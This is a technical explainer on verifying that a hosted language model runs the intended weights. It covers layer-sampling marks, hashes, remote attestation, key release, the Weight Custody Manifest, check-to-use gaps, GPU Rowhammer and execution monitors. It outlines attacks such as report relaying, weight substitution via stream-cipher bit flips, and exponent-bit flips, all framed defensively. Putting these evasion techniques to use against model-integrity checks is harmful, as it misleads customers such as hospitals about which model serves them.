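For this model, Zhang and colleagues report only the case in which an attacker changes four layers, which favours their method. An attacker who can achieve the same effect by changing one layer has about a one in four chance of going undetected through a 1,000-token conversation, and may need only one harmful answer.

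The verifier could instead shuffle the 32 layers and check four at a time until it has covered them all. This would guarantee that it samples a lasting change within eight rounds. But an attacker who saw which layers had already passed could alter one of those and restore it before the next cycle. Choosing layers independently at random each round prevents this, because a layer that has just passed may be checked again in the next round.

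A verifier can also check the most likely targets more often. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that choosing layers better can cover up to 75% more of the attacked layers with the same amount of checking. Attackers who learn how the verifier chooses will target other layers, so it should still choose some at random.

### Changes that leave the mark intact

The calculation assumes that an altered layer always fails when the verifier checks it. In AttestLLM's tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four layers of the Llama model, and all four failed. When they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed, but about 85% of the bits were still correct, so an average of only three of the 20 bits in each layer were wrong. A smaller or more targeted change might leave every bit correct, and the verifier would then miss it however many rounds it ran.

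A layer of this model has roughly 200 million weights, far more than 20 bits can identify. AttestLLM relies on the attacker not knowing the secret inputs and matrices, and its tests don't include a change designed to preserve the mark.

The verifier already copies whole layers into protected memory, so it could hash them there and compare the results with 32 stored hashes. This would detect a single changed weight in any layer it sampled, and the maker wouldn't have to alter the model. A mark might still be preferable if it accepted legitimate fine-tuning, but AttestLLM requires every bit to match and rejected the fine-tuned layers. A more tolerant mark could also accept an attacker's fine-tuning. Such marks are better suited to proving ownership, where a company wants to recognise its model even after a thief has modified it.

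An attacker can also leave the original weights alone and add a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional matrices, so every marked layer would still pass. To detect changes to the model's memory pages, AttestLLM relies on the hypervisor, which uses information from an operating system that AttestLLM assumes is trustworthy. An attacker who controls that operating system may be able to supply marked layers for the checks and run other weights. For a verifier meant to withstand a compromised operating system, this assumption is a bigger weakness than the sampling.

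### Choosing a test

On the rented server, the company should keep using an exact hash. If the company compiles or quantizes the 140 GB model, it can do so once and publish a signed hash of the result. If a device has to fine-tune its own copy, it is safest to do this inside the protected environment, which can then hash the new weights and sign the hash before the weights leave.

Test inputs suit a customer who has no access to the weights and no attestation. The hospital could use them to watch for changes in a service it already uses, and treat an alarm as a reason to ask the company questions. On the server, running a few test inputs after loading the model could reveal a faulty driver or accelerator that the hash can't detect.

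Random checks of layers make sense on phones that can't run the whole model in protected memory, provided the operating system is trustworthy. If the maker knows the exact weights, the verifier should hash the sampled layers. A hidden mark makes more sense for a device maker mainly worried that resellers will install a different model, because AttestLLM detected wholesale replacement more reliably than other changes.

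## How can someone far away know that the check took place?

The hash check on the rented server convinces only people who can watch it, and the hospital can't. The hospital has a network address and the company's assurance that a model verifier compared the hash of 140 GB of weights with the right reference value. Remote attestation adds a report, signed by the server's processor, that an appraiser can examine before the hospital sends any patient records. Birkholz and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a healthcare system refuses to send health records to a machine unless the machine is known to be in a good state.

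### From challenge to decision

The appraiser sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. Software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) passes the nonce to the processor and requests a report. The processor combines the nonce with the CVM's measurements and signs the result with a key that the host can't read. The appraiser checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match its reference values. It tells the hospital whether the checks passed, and the hospital decides whether to send the records.

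The architecture in RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) also has roles for the organisations that supply the appraiser's information. An "Endorser", usually the manufacturer, vouches that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. A "Reference Value Provider" supplies the expected measurements. One organisation can hold several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose of the check. If the company built the CVM's image, published its hash and also appraised the reports, the hospital would again have to trust the company.

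The hospital therefore needs a way to link the expected hash to code that somebody has inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that publishing the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it can add something. The best of their three suggested remedies is a reproducible build, which lets each party compile the code and compare the results. Otherwise, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or all parties can adopt an image from an outside project that has already done this work.

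The nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the appraiser sent the challenge, so the hosting firm can't replay last month's report. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in the report may be much older than the signature. If the CVM started three weeks ago, a report signed today contains start-up measurements from then. Those measurements still identify the software that started, but they can't show whether an attacker took control of it yesterday.

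A signed timestamp could replace the nonce and save a round trip, but many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and would have to get the time from the host. In a third method, an outside service sends servers and appraisers the same new identifier at regular intervals. This suits large fleets because the appraiser doesn't have to store a separate nonce for every server.

### Passports and background checks

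Birkholz and colleagues describe two possible message orders. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to an appraiser, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. In the "passport model", the server first sends its evidence to the appraiser, receives a signed result, and then presents that result to any relying party that requests it.

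A passport is easier for customers because they need to recognise only the appraiser's signature, not the report formats of several chip manufacturers. The server can show the same passport to many customers, but the passport may be out of date by the time a customer sees it. In a background check, the server can answer the customer's own challenge, but the appraiser must be reachable at that moment. The customer also sees the raw evidence, which may reveal details of the server's software that would help an attacker.

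Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that uses both. The service, Model Vault Encrypted, runs Cohere's language models in CVMs. The customer runs a proxy, a small program on its own network that checks the service and encrypts each request. On AMD servers, the proxy does a background check by sending a new nonce, receiving the evidence and appraising it locally. The customer is then both relying party and appraiser, except that NVIDIA's online service appraises the evidence from the graphics card.

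On Intel servers, the CVM obtains a passport from Intel Trust Authority, an appraisal service that Intel runs. The passport is a signed token that the CVM has to renew every few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature and compares the measurements with the approved policy. Because Intel both makes the processor and appraises the report, a customer may want evidence about the appraisal service too. Intel offers signed reports showing that the service ran unmodified code inside SGX enclaves. These reports protect against a rogue employee at the service, but the customer still has to trust Intel's hardware.

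Cohere publishes the reference values as signed releases, records them in a public transparency log, and says that customers can rebuild the measured software from source. Cohere also supplies the proxy. A malicious proxy could accept anything, so a customer who wants to check Cohere has to inspect the proxy too.

### Putting the model into the report

A passing report does not necessarily identify the model. Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, kernel, inference program, container policy, and the graphics card's firmware and driver, but not the weights. If the inference program can load any weights, its measurement is the same whichever model it serves. The hospital needs a report that also covers the model, and there are two ways to produce one.

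One way is to put the model's root hash into the measured start-up configuration, as Tinfoil's Modelwrap does by including it in the kernel's command line. The attestation report then proves that the CVM started with this root hash and with a kernel that the appraiser can identify. The appraiser knows from the kernel's code and settings that the kernel will reject any block of the model that doesn't match the root hash.

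The report doesn't prove that every block on the disk is correct, or even that the model has loaded. An altered block causes an error only when a program tries to read it. That error is enough to protect the hospital, provided the inference program takes its weights only from the checked disk. A program that could also download weights from the internet could run a different model without changing the report. The appraiser has to rule this out by examining the program's code.

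In the other method, a measured model verifier hashes the files after start-up and adds the result to the report. On Intel TDX, the verifier can extend one of the run-time registers with the model's hash, h. The server sends the appraiser a list of everything that went into the register, and the appraiser recomputes the final value to confirm that the list is complete. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers, but software in the CVM can write any value to a 64-byte data field that the processor signs along with the measurements.

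Such a report proves only that software in the CVM recorded h before the processor signed. To conclude that the model has this hash, the appraiser must also know that the measured verifier computed h from the actual files, that the model runs from the copy the verifier hashed, and that no other program in the CVM could have written h. Recording h in the data field is riskier than recording it in a register, because an attacker who takes over a program allowed to request reports can put the correct hash in the field without hashing anything. A register has a similar weakness if untrusted programs can extend it, though they can't erase what the verifier has already recorded.

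| | Root hash in the start-up configuration | Hash that the verifier adds later |
|---|---|---|
| What the report proves | The CVM started with this root hash and this software | Software in the CVM recorded this hash before the processor signed |
| What the appraiser must know about the software | It loads weights only from the disk that the root hash covers | The verifier hashed the real files, the model runs from that copy, and no other program can write the hash |
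| When the software checks the weights | At each read from disk | Once, before the model runs |
| How to change the model | Restart the CVM with a new root hash | Hash and load another model, with a new report |

For the rented server, the root hash is better because it relies less on the behaviour of software after start-up. The later hash suits a server that switches between models during the day, or a phone app that downloads its model after the protected VM has started.

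Both kinds of report describe the CVM, but a cryptographic proof can cover a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves a specific model generated a specific reply, so the customer doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The operator first spends about 39 minutes committing to the 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and the customer's computer can check it in about 17 seconds. The work takes about 72 times as much graphics card time as ordinary use of the model, so the hospital might ask for proofs of a few sampled answers, but probably not for all of them.

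### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose the hosting firm runs two servers. The first is a genuine CVM with the original model. The hospital connects to the second, an ordinary machine with the cheaper quantized copy. When the hospital's challenge arrives, the second server forwards it to the first and passes back the first server's report. The signature is valid, the measurements are right, and the nonce is the one the appraiser sent, so the hospital sends its records to the second server.

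To prevent this, the appraiser has to know that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection. The CVM creates a key pair when it starts and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then includes the public key in the value that goes into the report's data field, for example

data = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ model hash).

A SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes long, exactly the size of the field. The model hash is needed only if the verifier computed it after start-up. The appraiser recomputes the value from the three parts, and the hospital encrypts its records with the public key. The second server can still forward the report, but it can't decrypt the records.

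In Cohere's service, the confidential virtual machine (CVM) creates the key pair, the attestation report's data field carries the public key, and the customer's proxy encrypts every request with that key. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, handles only encrypted data. When many CVMs share the work, each must pass the same policy before the proxy trusts it.

The protection ends where the requests are decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common arrangement in which the service provider decrypts requests before forwarding them to the protected environment. They object because the provider can read the requests. The provider can also send them to a different model, and a valid report from the CVM would not reveal this. The hospital should therefore require that requests be decrypted only inside the CVM and that answers be encrypted there. The code that handles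 the private key must be part of the measured image, since a program that exported the key would let any machine impersonate the CVM.

### Withholding the key

The protection described so far depends on the hospital refusing to send its records after a bad report. A company with private weights can also enforce the check itself. It stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a key service, which releases the key only to a machine whose report passes. If the host skips the attestation, it can't decrypt the 140 GB of weights.

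The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has four steps:

1. An outside key service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The protected environment opens an encrypted connection to the key service through programs on the untrusted host.
3. It sends a signed report that contains a public key it has just created.
4. The key service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back.

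The new public key also prevents the relay trick, because a machine that forwards another machine's report gets a reply it can't decrypt. The key service often holds a master key instead of the weights' key. The weights' key is stored beside the weights, encrypted under the master key, and the environment sends it with the report for the service to decrypt. This way, the master key never leaves the service.

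The program inside the environment is a general-purpose loader. It contains no weights or secrets, so anyone can inspect it, and the same measured image can load many models. This is convenient for the model's owner, but it means the image's measurement doesn't identify which model was loaded.

The key service can be in one of three places. The easiest option is the cloud provider's own key service, in an account that belongs to the model's owner. Such services may already be able to check reports from the provider's protected environments. But the provider runs the service and could bypass its rules. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could also edit those rules and decrypt the weights without any report.

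If the owner instead runs a key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud provider, attackers can no longer get in by editing the cloud account's policy. But the owner then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider both protecting the keys and checking the reports difficult engineering tasks.

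In the third arrangement, the key service runs inside the same protected environment as the model, and the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Some environments have no permanent storage of their own. They can keep the key only in protected memory, which is lost at shutdown, so they have to stay on all the time. The owner would also have to appraise the environment before entrusting the model to it, because no outside service could withhold the key later.

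The second option fits the rented server best. The aim is to guard against the hosting firm, so leaving the key with that firm makes little sense. The third option adds a lot of work for a server that restarts regularly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every release of a key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

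### Attesting the accelerator

The weights end up in the graphics card's memory, which the main processor's report doesn't cover. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its recent data-centre cards during manufacture, so that the card can sign a report on its own firmware and settings. NVIDIA also publishes signed reference values to compare with the report.

The appraiser needs reports from both the card and the processor, because a genuine card could be receiving altered weights from an unprotected program. Intel explains that trust in the card depends on the processor's protected environment, which sets up the encrypted channel to the card and controls what passes through it. RFC 9334 calls a machine like this a composite device, in which one part collects the evidence from the others and sends it on.

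In 2026, NVIDIA published two architectures for running private models on a customer's own machines. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines, the model's provider builds and signs the CVM's image, encrypts the model and writes the rules for releasing the key. The customer's staff or a contractor starts the CVM. Software inside it collects evidence from the processor, the graphics card and the guest system, all tied to the same nonce. The appraiser rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and a card in an unapproved state. If everything passes, a key broker releases the key and the CVM decrypts the model in protected memory. The service accepts requests only after the model is decrypted.

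The second architecture is for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many servers. The programs come in packages called containers, and an untrusted scheduler decides where they run. Each group of containers gets its own small CVM. The operator could otherwise start a genuine CVM and run the wrong program in it, so NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes expands the evidence to include the identity of the container image and the rules for running it.

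The measured image includes the kernel, drivers, inference program and configuration, according to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*. A change to any of them changes the measurements, and the new values need approval before the keys become available again. The encrypted weights can be in the image, on separate storage, or sent over the network after start-up. In the last two cases, the attestation report identifies the software that will receive the key but not the model that the software will decrypt.

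The division of trust also favours the provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model's provider. The customer never sees the weights and usually doesn't see all the source code. For customers who need more assurance, NVIDIA suggests source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds. A hospital that worries about the company substituting a model needs this extra assurance.

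These protections slow the model down very little. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on its Blackwell Ultra cards, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% with the protections on, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests. Attestation usually happens once at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests.

The customer has to take more on trust from NVIDIA than from the processor makers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the protection works from scattered documents and experiments, because NVIDIA hasn't published full specifications. NVIDIA makes the card and supplies the reference values. In Cohere's service, NVIDIA also judges the card's evidence, and Intel Trust Authority forwards such evidence to NVIDIA too.

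### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems records who may receive a key in its own format. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, provides a common format for these rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, which OPAQUE's Imran Siddique wrote in September 2026, explains that the manifest names the exact weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a server must present. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign the manifest.

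The key service must be configured in advance to accept a specific manifest. Anyone can write a lenient manifest and sign it with their own keys, so a server that supplied its own manifest could approve itself. The rest works as in the earlier designs. The key service sends a single-use challenge, the environment returns reports from the processor and, where the manifest requires it, the graphics card, and the service then releases a key encrypted for that environment.

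WCM also limits how long a server can keep the key. The protected software must renew its permission at set intervals, or stop serving and erase the key. This lets the builder withdraw a model after release, which a one-time check can't do. The limit depends on a time source that the host can't hold back, and on software that erases the key from memory. Siddique notes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove the key was erased.

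A public example uses two requests to show how a program decides whether to release a key. The first request contains the approved measurement, so the program releases a placeholder key. The second contains the measurement of a modified server, and the program refuses it because the manifest doesn't list that measurement. The example doesn't use a model or protected hardware.

The same limit applies to the standard's 91 public tests, all of which the reference software passes. They use synthetic evidence with made-up certificates in place of the chip makers' own, and they don't check a graphics card's signature. The tests therefore show that the program follows its rules when the evidence has a known form, but not that it can recognise genuine evidence from a real server. OPAQUE has also run the exchange on real hardware, with an NVIDIA H100 card and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and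 Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. A company that adopts WCM would still have to test it on the machines it plans to use.

### What the machine learns about the model

Siddique told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer". Key release generally does the same. The model's owner examines the machine and decides whether it may have the model. The machine receives a key and an encrypted file, but neither proves that the model is genuine.

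Some kinds of encryption hide data without protecting it from changes. In a stream cipher, for example, the program combines each bit of the file P with a bit of a secret stream S, so that the stored file is C = P ⊕ S. The symbol ⊕ means that the result is 1 when the two bits differ. An attacker who flips a bit of C flips the same bit of the decrypted weights. If the private model shares some layers with a public one, the attacker also knows P for those layers and can store

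C′ = C ⊕ P ⊕ P′

instead. The machine then decrypts C′ to P′, the attacker's own weights, without the attacker ever learning the key.

Authenticated encryption prevents this. It adds a short tag that only someone with the key can compute, and the machine rejects data whose tag doesn't match. Large files usually have one tag per piece, so each tag must also cover the piece's position and the model's revision. Otherwise, an attacker could reorder pieces or replace them with ones from an older release encrypted with the same key.

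A correct tag proves only that somebody with the key encrypted the model. The host controls the network, so it could direct the CVM to its own key service, which would supply the key for a substitute model whose tags would all be correct. The measured image therefore has to contain the genuine key service's public key, and the loader has to reject any other key service. A correct tag then shows that the model comes from someone the key's owner entrusted with the key.

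That still doesn't protect the hospital from the company. If the company runs the key service, it can encrypt the cheaper quantized model with its own key and release that key to a genuine CVM. The hospital needs the model's hash in the report, or a check of the maker's signature in the measured code. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly advise businesses that run open-weight models to use signatures to confirm that a model matches the published one before testing how it behaves. WCM can link its manifest to an OpenSSF signature for the same purpose, but the link is optional. A model verifier on a server with private weights should therefore check the decrypted model against its reference value, even after the key service has accepted the server.

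## Can the model change between the check and its use?

A model verifier checks the weights before the accelerator uses them. Anyone who can write to the weights in between can make the server run a model that the verifier never checked, however strong the hash is. This interval is the *gap between check and use*, which security engineers call time-of-check to time-of-use.

On the rented server, the weights take seconds or minutes to load from disk into the accelerator's memory, where they stay for days or weeks. The accelerator rereads nearly all 140 GB for every token the model generates, so the hospital needs the weights to stay correct for as long as the service runs.

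### From the disk to the accelerator

On the disk, checking each block at every read, as dm-verity does, closes the gap.

The checked blocks then stay in main memory until the serving software copies them to the accelerator. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects them there from the host's kernel and from malicious peripherals that access memory directly, but this protection helps only if the software loads the same copy that it checked.

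Next, the weights cross the link to the accelerator, usually PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Authenticated encryption lets the accelerator detect changes made on the way. As with stored weights, its authentication tags must also cover the order of the pieces of the model.

The host normally controls the accelerator and can write to its memory. An accelerator with a confidential mode can block this access, and the appraiser can use its attestation report to confirm that the mode is on. With the mode on, the remaining threats are memory faults and software that is allowed to use the accelerator.

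| Where the weights are | Who could change them after the check | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | The hosting firm or anyone else with access to the storage | Check every block each time the server reads it |
| Main memory | The host's kernel or hypervisor, or a peripheral | Keep the checked copy in protected memory and load that copy |
| Link to the accelerator | Host software or a device on the link | Encrypt the traffic and add tags that reveal changes |
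| Accelerator memory | The host or another program on the card | Attest the card and reserve it for one CVM |

NVIDIA's GPUDirect, used in some servers, undermines the first two protections because it can send data from storage to the accelerator without passing it through the main processor. This makes loading faster, but the weights bypass any check that runs on the main processor. An operator who wants this speed has to check the weights after they reach the accelerator.

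### Intel Labs' proposal to hash on the accelerator

In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs proposed moving the check to the accelerator. They argue that the usual arrangement suits large models poorly because the main processor hashes the weights and a different chip then uses them. An attacker who can reach the link between the two chips or the accelerator's memory can change the weights after the hash. If the accelerator hashes the copy in its own memory and then runs that copy, any earlier changes to the weights on the disk, in main memory or on the link will change the hash.

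This closes only the short part of the gap, since somebody could still change the weights after the accelerator has hashed them. It also requires protection that the proposed system doesn't yet have. A table in the paper lists faster hashing and PyTorch integration for both current hardware and future hardware that supports TDX Connect, Intel's extension of CVM protection to accelerators. It lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only for hardware with TDX Connect. Until that hardware is available, a compromised host could fake the result of the check. NVIDIA's confidential cards already offer attestation and an encrypted link, so a similar check might be possible on them sooner, but Spoczynski and Melara leave support for NVIDIA and AMD accelerators to future work.

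The paper's method for models too large for one card reopens the gap. It has four steps:

1. Divide the model into chunks that fit in the accelerator's memory.
2. Load a chunk, hash it, save the hash and free the memory. Repeat this for every chunk.
3. Build a hash tree from the saved hashes.
4. Compare the root hash with the expected value.

By the time the accelerator compares the root hash, it has discarded the chunks and kept only their hashes. The server then has to load the model again to run it, and the method doesn't check this second copy. The accelerator could fix this by keeping the chunk hashes after the root hash matches and checking each chunk against them during the real load. Spoczynski and Melara also describe splitting a model across several cards, each of which hashes its own share. That suits the 140 GB model better, because two 80 GB cards could each hash half of the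 model and keep it.

The paper's sample program for loading a model has a similar flaw. It reads the file and hashes the contents on the accelerator, then passes the file's path to PyTorch, which reads the file again to load the model. An attacker who controls the storage can supply the original for the first reading and an altered model for the second. PyTorch also loads the model into main memory, so the weights must still cross the link after the check. The program could avoid the second reading by building the model from the bytes it has already hashed.

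The sample program also marks the file as verified after computing its hash, without comparing the hash with an expected value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. The published listing is abridged, so the full program may do more, but a loader copied from the listing and used without keys would accept any readable file.

### How much faster is it?

Speed is a large part of the case for the accelerator, but the Intel Labs paper has no measurements in its section on performance results. The paper's estimates for the main processor are also inconsistent. Spoczynski and Melara write that hashing 100 GB can take several minutes, but they also estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours. At that rate, 100 GB would take only 36 to 72 seconds.

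They also expect the accelerator to check a gigabyte in under a millisecond, which requires reading more than 1 TB a second. A fast accelerator's memory can deliver that, but by their figures the PCIe link carries 32 GB a second. A gigabyte therefore takes about 31 milliseconds to reach the card, and the full 140 GB takes over 4 seconds, so checking a gigabyte in under a millisecond is conceivable only if the weights are already on the card.

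*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured a working version of the idea. Each step of ordinary SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so an accelerator's thousands of parallel threads are of little use. Sentry instead divides the weights into 8 KB blocks, hashes each block in its own thread, and builds a hash tree from the results. PyTorch scatters a model's layers around the accelerator's memory. Copying them into one continuous stretch would need room for a second copy of the model, so the fastest version of Sentry hashes each layer in place, using a table of addresses.

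On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card, this version was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor. With SHA-256, the gain was at most 30 times, because recent processors have special instructions for that function. Even that figure overstates the accelerator's advantage, because the main processor computed an ordinary sequential hash when it could have hashed blocks in parallel on its 64 cores. The largest of the six models, GPT2-XL, has about 1.6 billion weights, so the tests don't show how the method performs on a model spread over several cards.

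Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's machine is honest and that attackers act only before the weights reach the card. On the hospital's rented server, the CVM's measured software would have to include the code that starts the hash and reads the result. The model's maker would also have to publish a hash computed with Sentry's method, because a hash of the layers in memory doesn't match an ordinary hash of the files.

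### Flaws in the serving software

Once the model is running, an attacker may be able to change it from inside the CVM by sending a request that exploits a bug in the serving software. The CVM's isolation doesn't prevent this, because the serving software already has access to the weights. The start-up measurements in the attestation report stay the same, so they don't reveal the change.

Chantasantitam and colleagues point to known vulnerabilities in widely used libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. An attacker could exploit one to overwrite the weights after the verifier has measured them, or to make the program take a different path without changing the weights. On a server that holds several models, for instance, a request for the 70-billion-weight model might go to the 8-billion-weight one.

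*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues) divides attacks of this kind into three groups: those that inject new code, those that redirect the program to existing code that shouldn't run at that point, and those that change only data. Processors and compilers have good defenses against the first two, such as making code read-only and keeping a protected copy of return addresses. But weights are data, so an attacker can replace them without triggering those defenses.

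A more privileged layer in the CVM can make the weights read-only in main memory, but this does not protect the copy on the accelerator. Lin and colleagues cite research in which memory bugs in programs running on NVIDIA cards let attackers tamper with models there.

### Flipped bits in the accelerator's memory

Rowhammer attacks can change the weights without any bug in the software. The accuracy losses in *GPUHammer*, 56% to 80% across five well-known image models, each took only one flipped bit. One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent and ten for the remaining digits. Its size is usually

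2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + digits/1024).

Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and one number that large can outweigh the rest of the calculation.

GPUHammer produced only eight bit flips on one RTX A6000, with error correction switched off. Later attacks on the same type of card produced many more. Lin and colleagues count about 16 flips per gigabyte for GPUHammer, 758 for the 2026 attack GDDRHammer, and more than 114,000 for their own attack, GPUThor.

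Error-correcting memory, the usual defense, stores extra bits with each small group of data. On these cards it can repair one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the group to another wrong value without reporting an error. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 groups with two flips and only two groups with three, across four types of card. Error correction would therefore turn most of these attacks on weights into crashes, which a hospital would presumably prefer to wrong answers. With error correction on, their A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset.

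The greater danger is that an attacker corrupts the tables that control access to the card's memory. This can give the attacker's program access to all of that memory, so it can rewrite any number of weights without having to flip each bit individually. Lin and colleagues gained this access with error correction on, after about four days of preparation on a card that they had to themselves, and then took full control of the host computer.

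The rented server is probably safer than these results suggest. The attack worked on four workstation cards but not on any of the other card models that Lin and colleagues tried. Those included the A30, the only one with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which large data-centre accelerators also use. They caution that the other cards may have different defenses that a more sophisticated attack could defeat. The attacker also has to run programs on the same card, so the company should reserve its cards for one CVM.

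NVIDIA updated its guidance after GPUThor. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with hardware that restricts what the card can access in the host's memory. It also advises operators to use data-centre cards where security matters most, and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone can't fix the problem. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, which limits monitoring. They suggest stronger error correction, memory that tracks how often programs access each row, and integrity checks built into the memory.

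### Hashing the weights again while the model runs

A verifier could detect both kinds of change by hashing the weights on the accelerator at intervals. AttestLLM repeats its checks in this way but samples only a few layers at a time. Hashing all the weights each time may be practical, because it requires reading the 140 GB once, which is about as much memory traffic as generating one token. The accelerator would also have to compute the hash.

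The Sentry results allow a rough estimate of the total. GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds to hash on the main processor, and the largest speedup, 269 times, was for the same model. If that speedup is relative to the 26 seconds, the card hashed about 6 GB in a tenth of a second. At that speed, one card would hash the 140 GB model in about two seconds. Repeating this every ten minutes would use less than 0.5% of the card's time. Repeating it every 30 seconds, the interval in one of the Intel Labs paper's sample commands, would use about 7%.

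Periodic checks would be a useful addition to the rented server, but they can't prove that every answer came from the right weights. An attacker who knows the schedule could change the weights after one check and restore them before the next, so the verifier should vary the timing. The code that starts the hash also needs to run in its own protected layer, which the serving software can't access, and that layer needs a reliable way to communicate with the card.

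### EVOLVE: recording what produced an answer

Ideally, a customer would receive evidence about each answer, which researchers call *proof of execution*. This evidence is meant to show that a particular program ran when the customer asked and that nothing else affected the result. Earlier systems provided it mainly for small embedded chips with special hardware. EVOLVE, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, provides it in software inside a CVM.

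EVOLVE has two parts. The first changes the program when the developer compiles it. The compiler inserts a call to a monitor wherever the program would write to memory, except for writes to local variables. It does the same for indirect calls, where the program works out the function's address while running. The second part is the monitor, which sits in the CVM's firmware, below the machine-learning program.

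Suppose a server holds a large and a small model, and the hospital asks for the large one. The monitor stores the hospital's input and marks the large model's code as the only code that may write the answer. Both models may use the same math library, so the monitor assigns it to the large model until the request ends. If the small model's code tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation.

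The record consists of four flags:

| Flag | Value at the start | When the monitor changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | To 1 when it starts the requested model |
| Finish | 0 | To 1 when the model returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | To 0 if code tries to change the input or the monitor's records, or if the wrong code tries to write the answer |
| Indirect calls | 1 | To 0 if the program calls another model's code or a forbidden part of the firmware |

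When the model finishes, the monitor puts the input, the answer and the flags into the data field of the attestation report. The hospital accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1. A hijacked program can't reset a flag, because the monitor also blocks writes to its own records. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved that the functions behind these checks meet their specifications, but they did not prove the whole monitor correct.

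The list of violations doesn't include writes to the weights. If a bug in the large model's code let an attacker overwrite its weights, and the memory holding them was writable, all four flags could still be 1. EVOLVE can show that the requested model's code produced the answer, but the weights need separate protection. The monitor already checks the destination of nearly every write, so it could probably protect the memory holding the weights the same way it protects the input.

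Monitoring each write takes about half a microsecond. In tests on Intel TDX, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees, which make few writes, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long. Networks that did more calculation between writes slowed down less, which is encouraging for larger models. The largest absolute delay for any network was less than 2 milliseconds per request.

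The largest of these models occupied 29 MB, about 4,800 times less than the 140 GB model on the rented server, and all of them ran on the main processor. NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system kernel, which EVOLVE does without, and monitoring every write in a kernel would add a lot of overhead. Most importantly, EVOLVE can't detect writes that the accelerator makes to its own memory, and the accelerator does almost all of a large language model's computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest first extending EVOLVE to language models that run on the main processor.

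### EXIA: recording everything that enters

EXIA, by Huang and colleagues, records a program's inputs instead of watching its writes. An attacker outside a protected environment has to send something in before they can exploit a bug there. If a trusted layer hashes every input before the program receives it, a malicious input leaves a trace even if it then takes over the program.

The trusted layer keeps a single running value, E. When input i arrives, the layer computes

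Eᵢ = H(Eᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(inputᵢ)).

This works like the measurement registers in a measured boot, so a later input can't erase the record of an earlier one. The customer keeps a copy of the inputs they sent and repeats the computation. If the customer's final value matches the server's, the program received exactly those inputs in that order. Together with the usual start-up measurement, a match rules out malicious input from the host. The customer's own inputs may still trigger bugs in the program, but Huang and colleagues treat those as reliability problems.

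The check works only if the host can't change an input after the trusted layer has hashed it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the layer runs at the highest privilege level inside the CVM. It copies each input into memory that the guest's operating system can't reach, hashes it there and sets a flag. The program won't run without the flag and clears it after reading the input, so the host can't make it process the same data twice. A second version, for the RISC-V research system Penglai, avoids the copying by removing the host's access to the memory page before hashing it. The program then uses the same page.

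If the server loads the model after start-up, the weights are an input too, so EXIA would hash them as they load. It would also record any later request that exploited a bug to change them. It wouldn't record a flipped bit, because that change isn't an input. Huang and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly.

The customer has to know every input, which severely limits where EXIA can be used. If the company's server also processes queries from other hospitals, one hospital can't compute the expected value without seeing the others' patient records. EXIA suits a server dedicated to one customer, or training on a public dataset.

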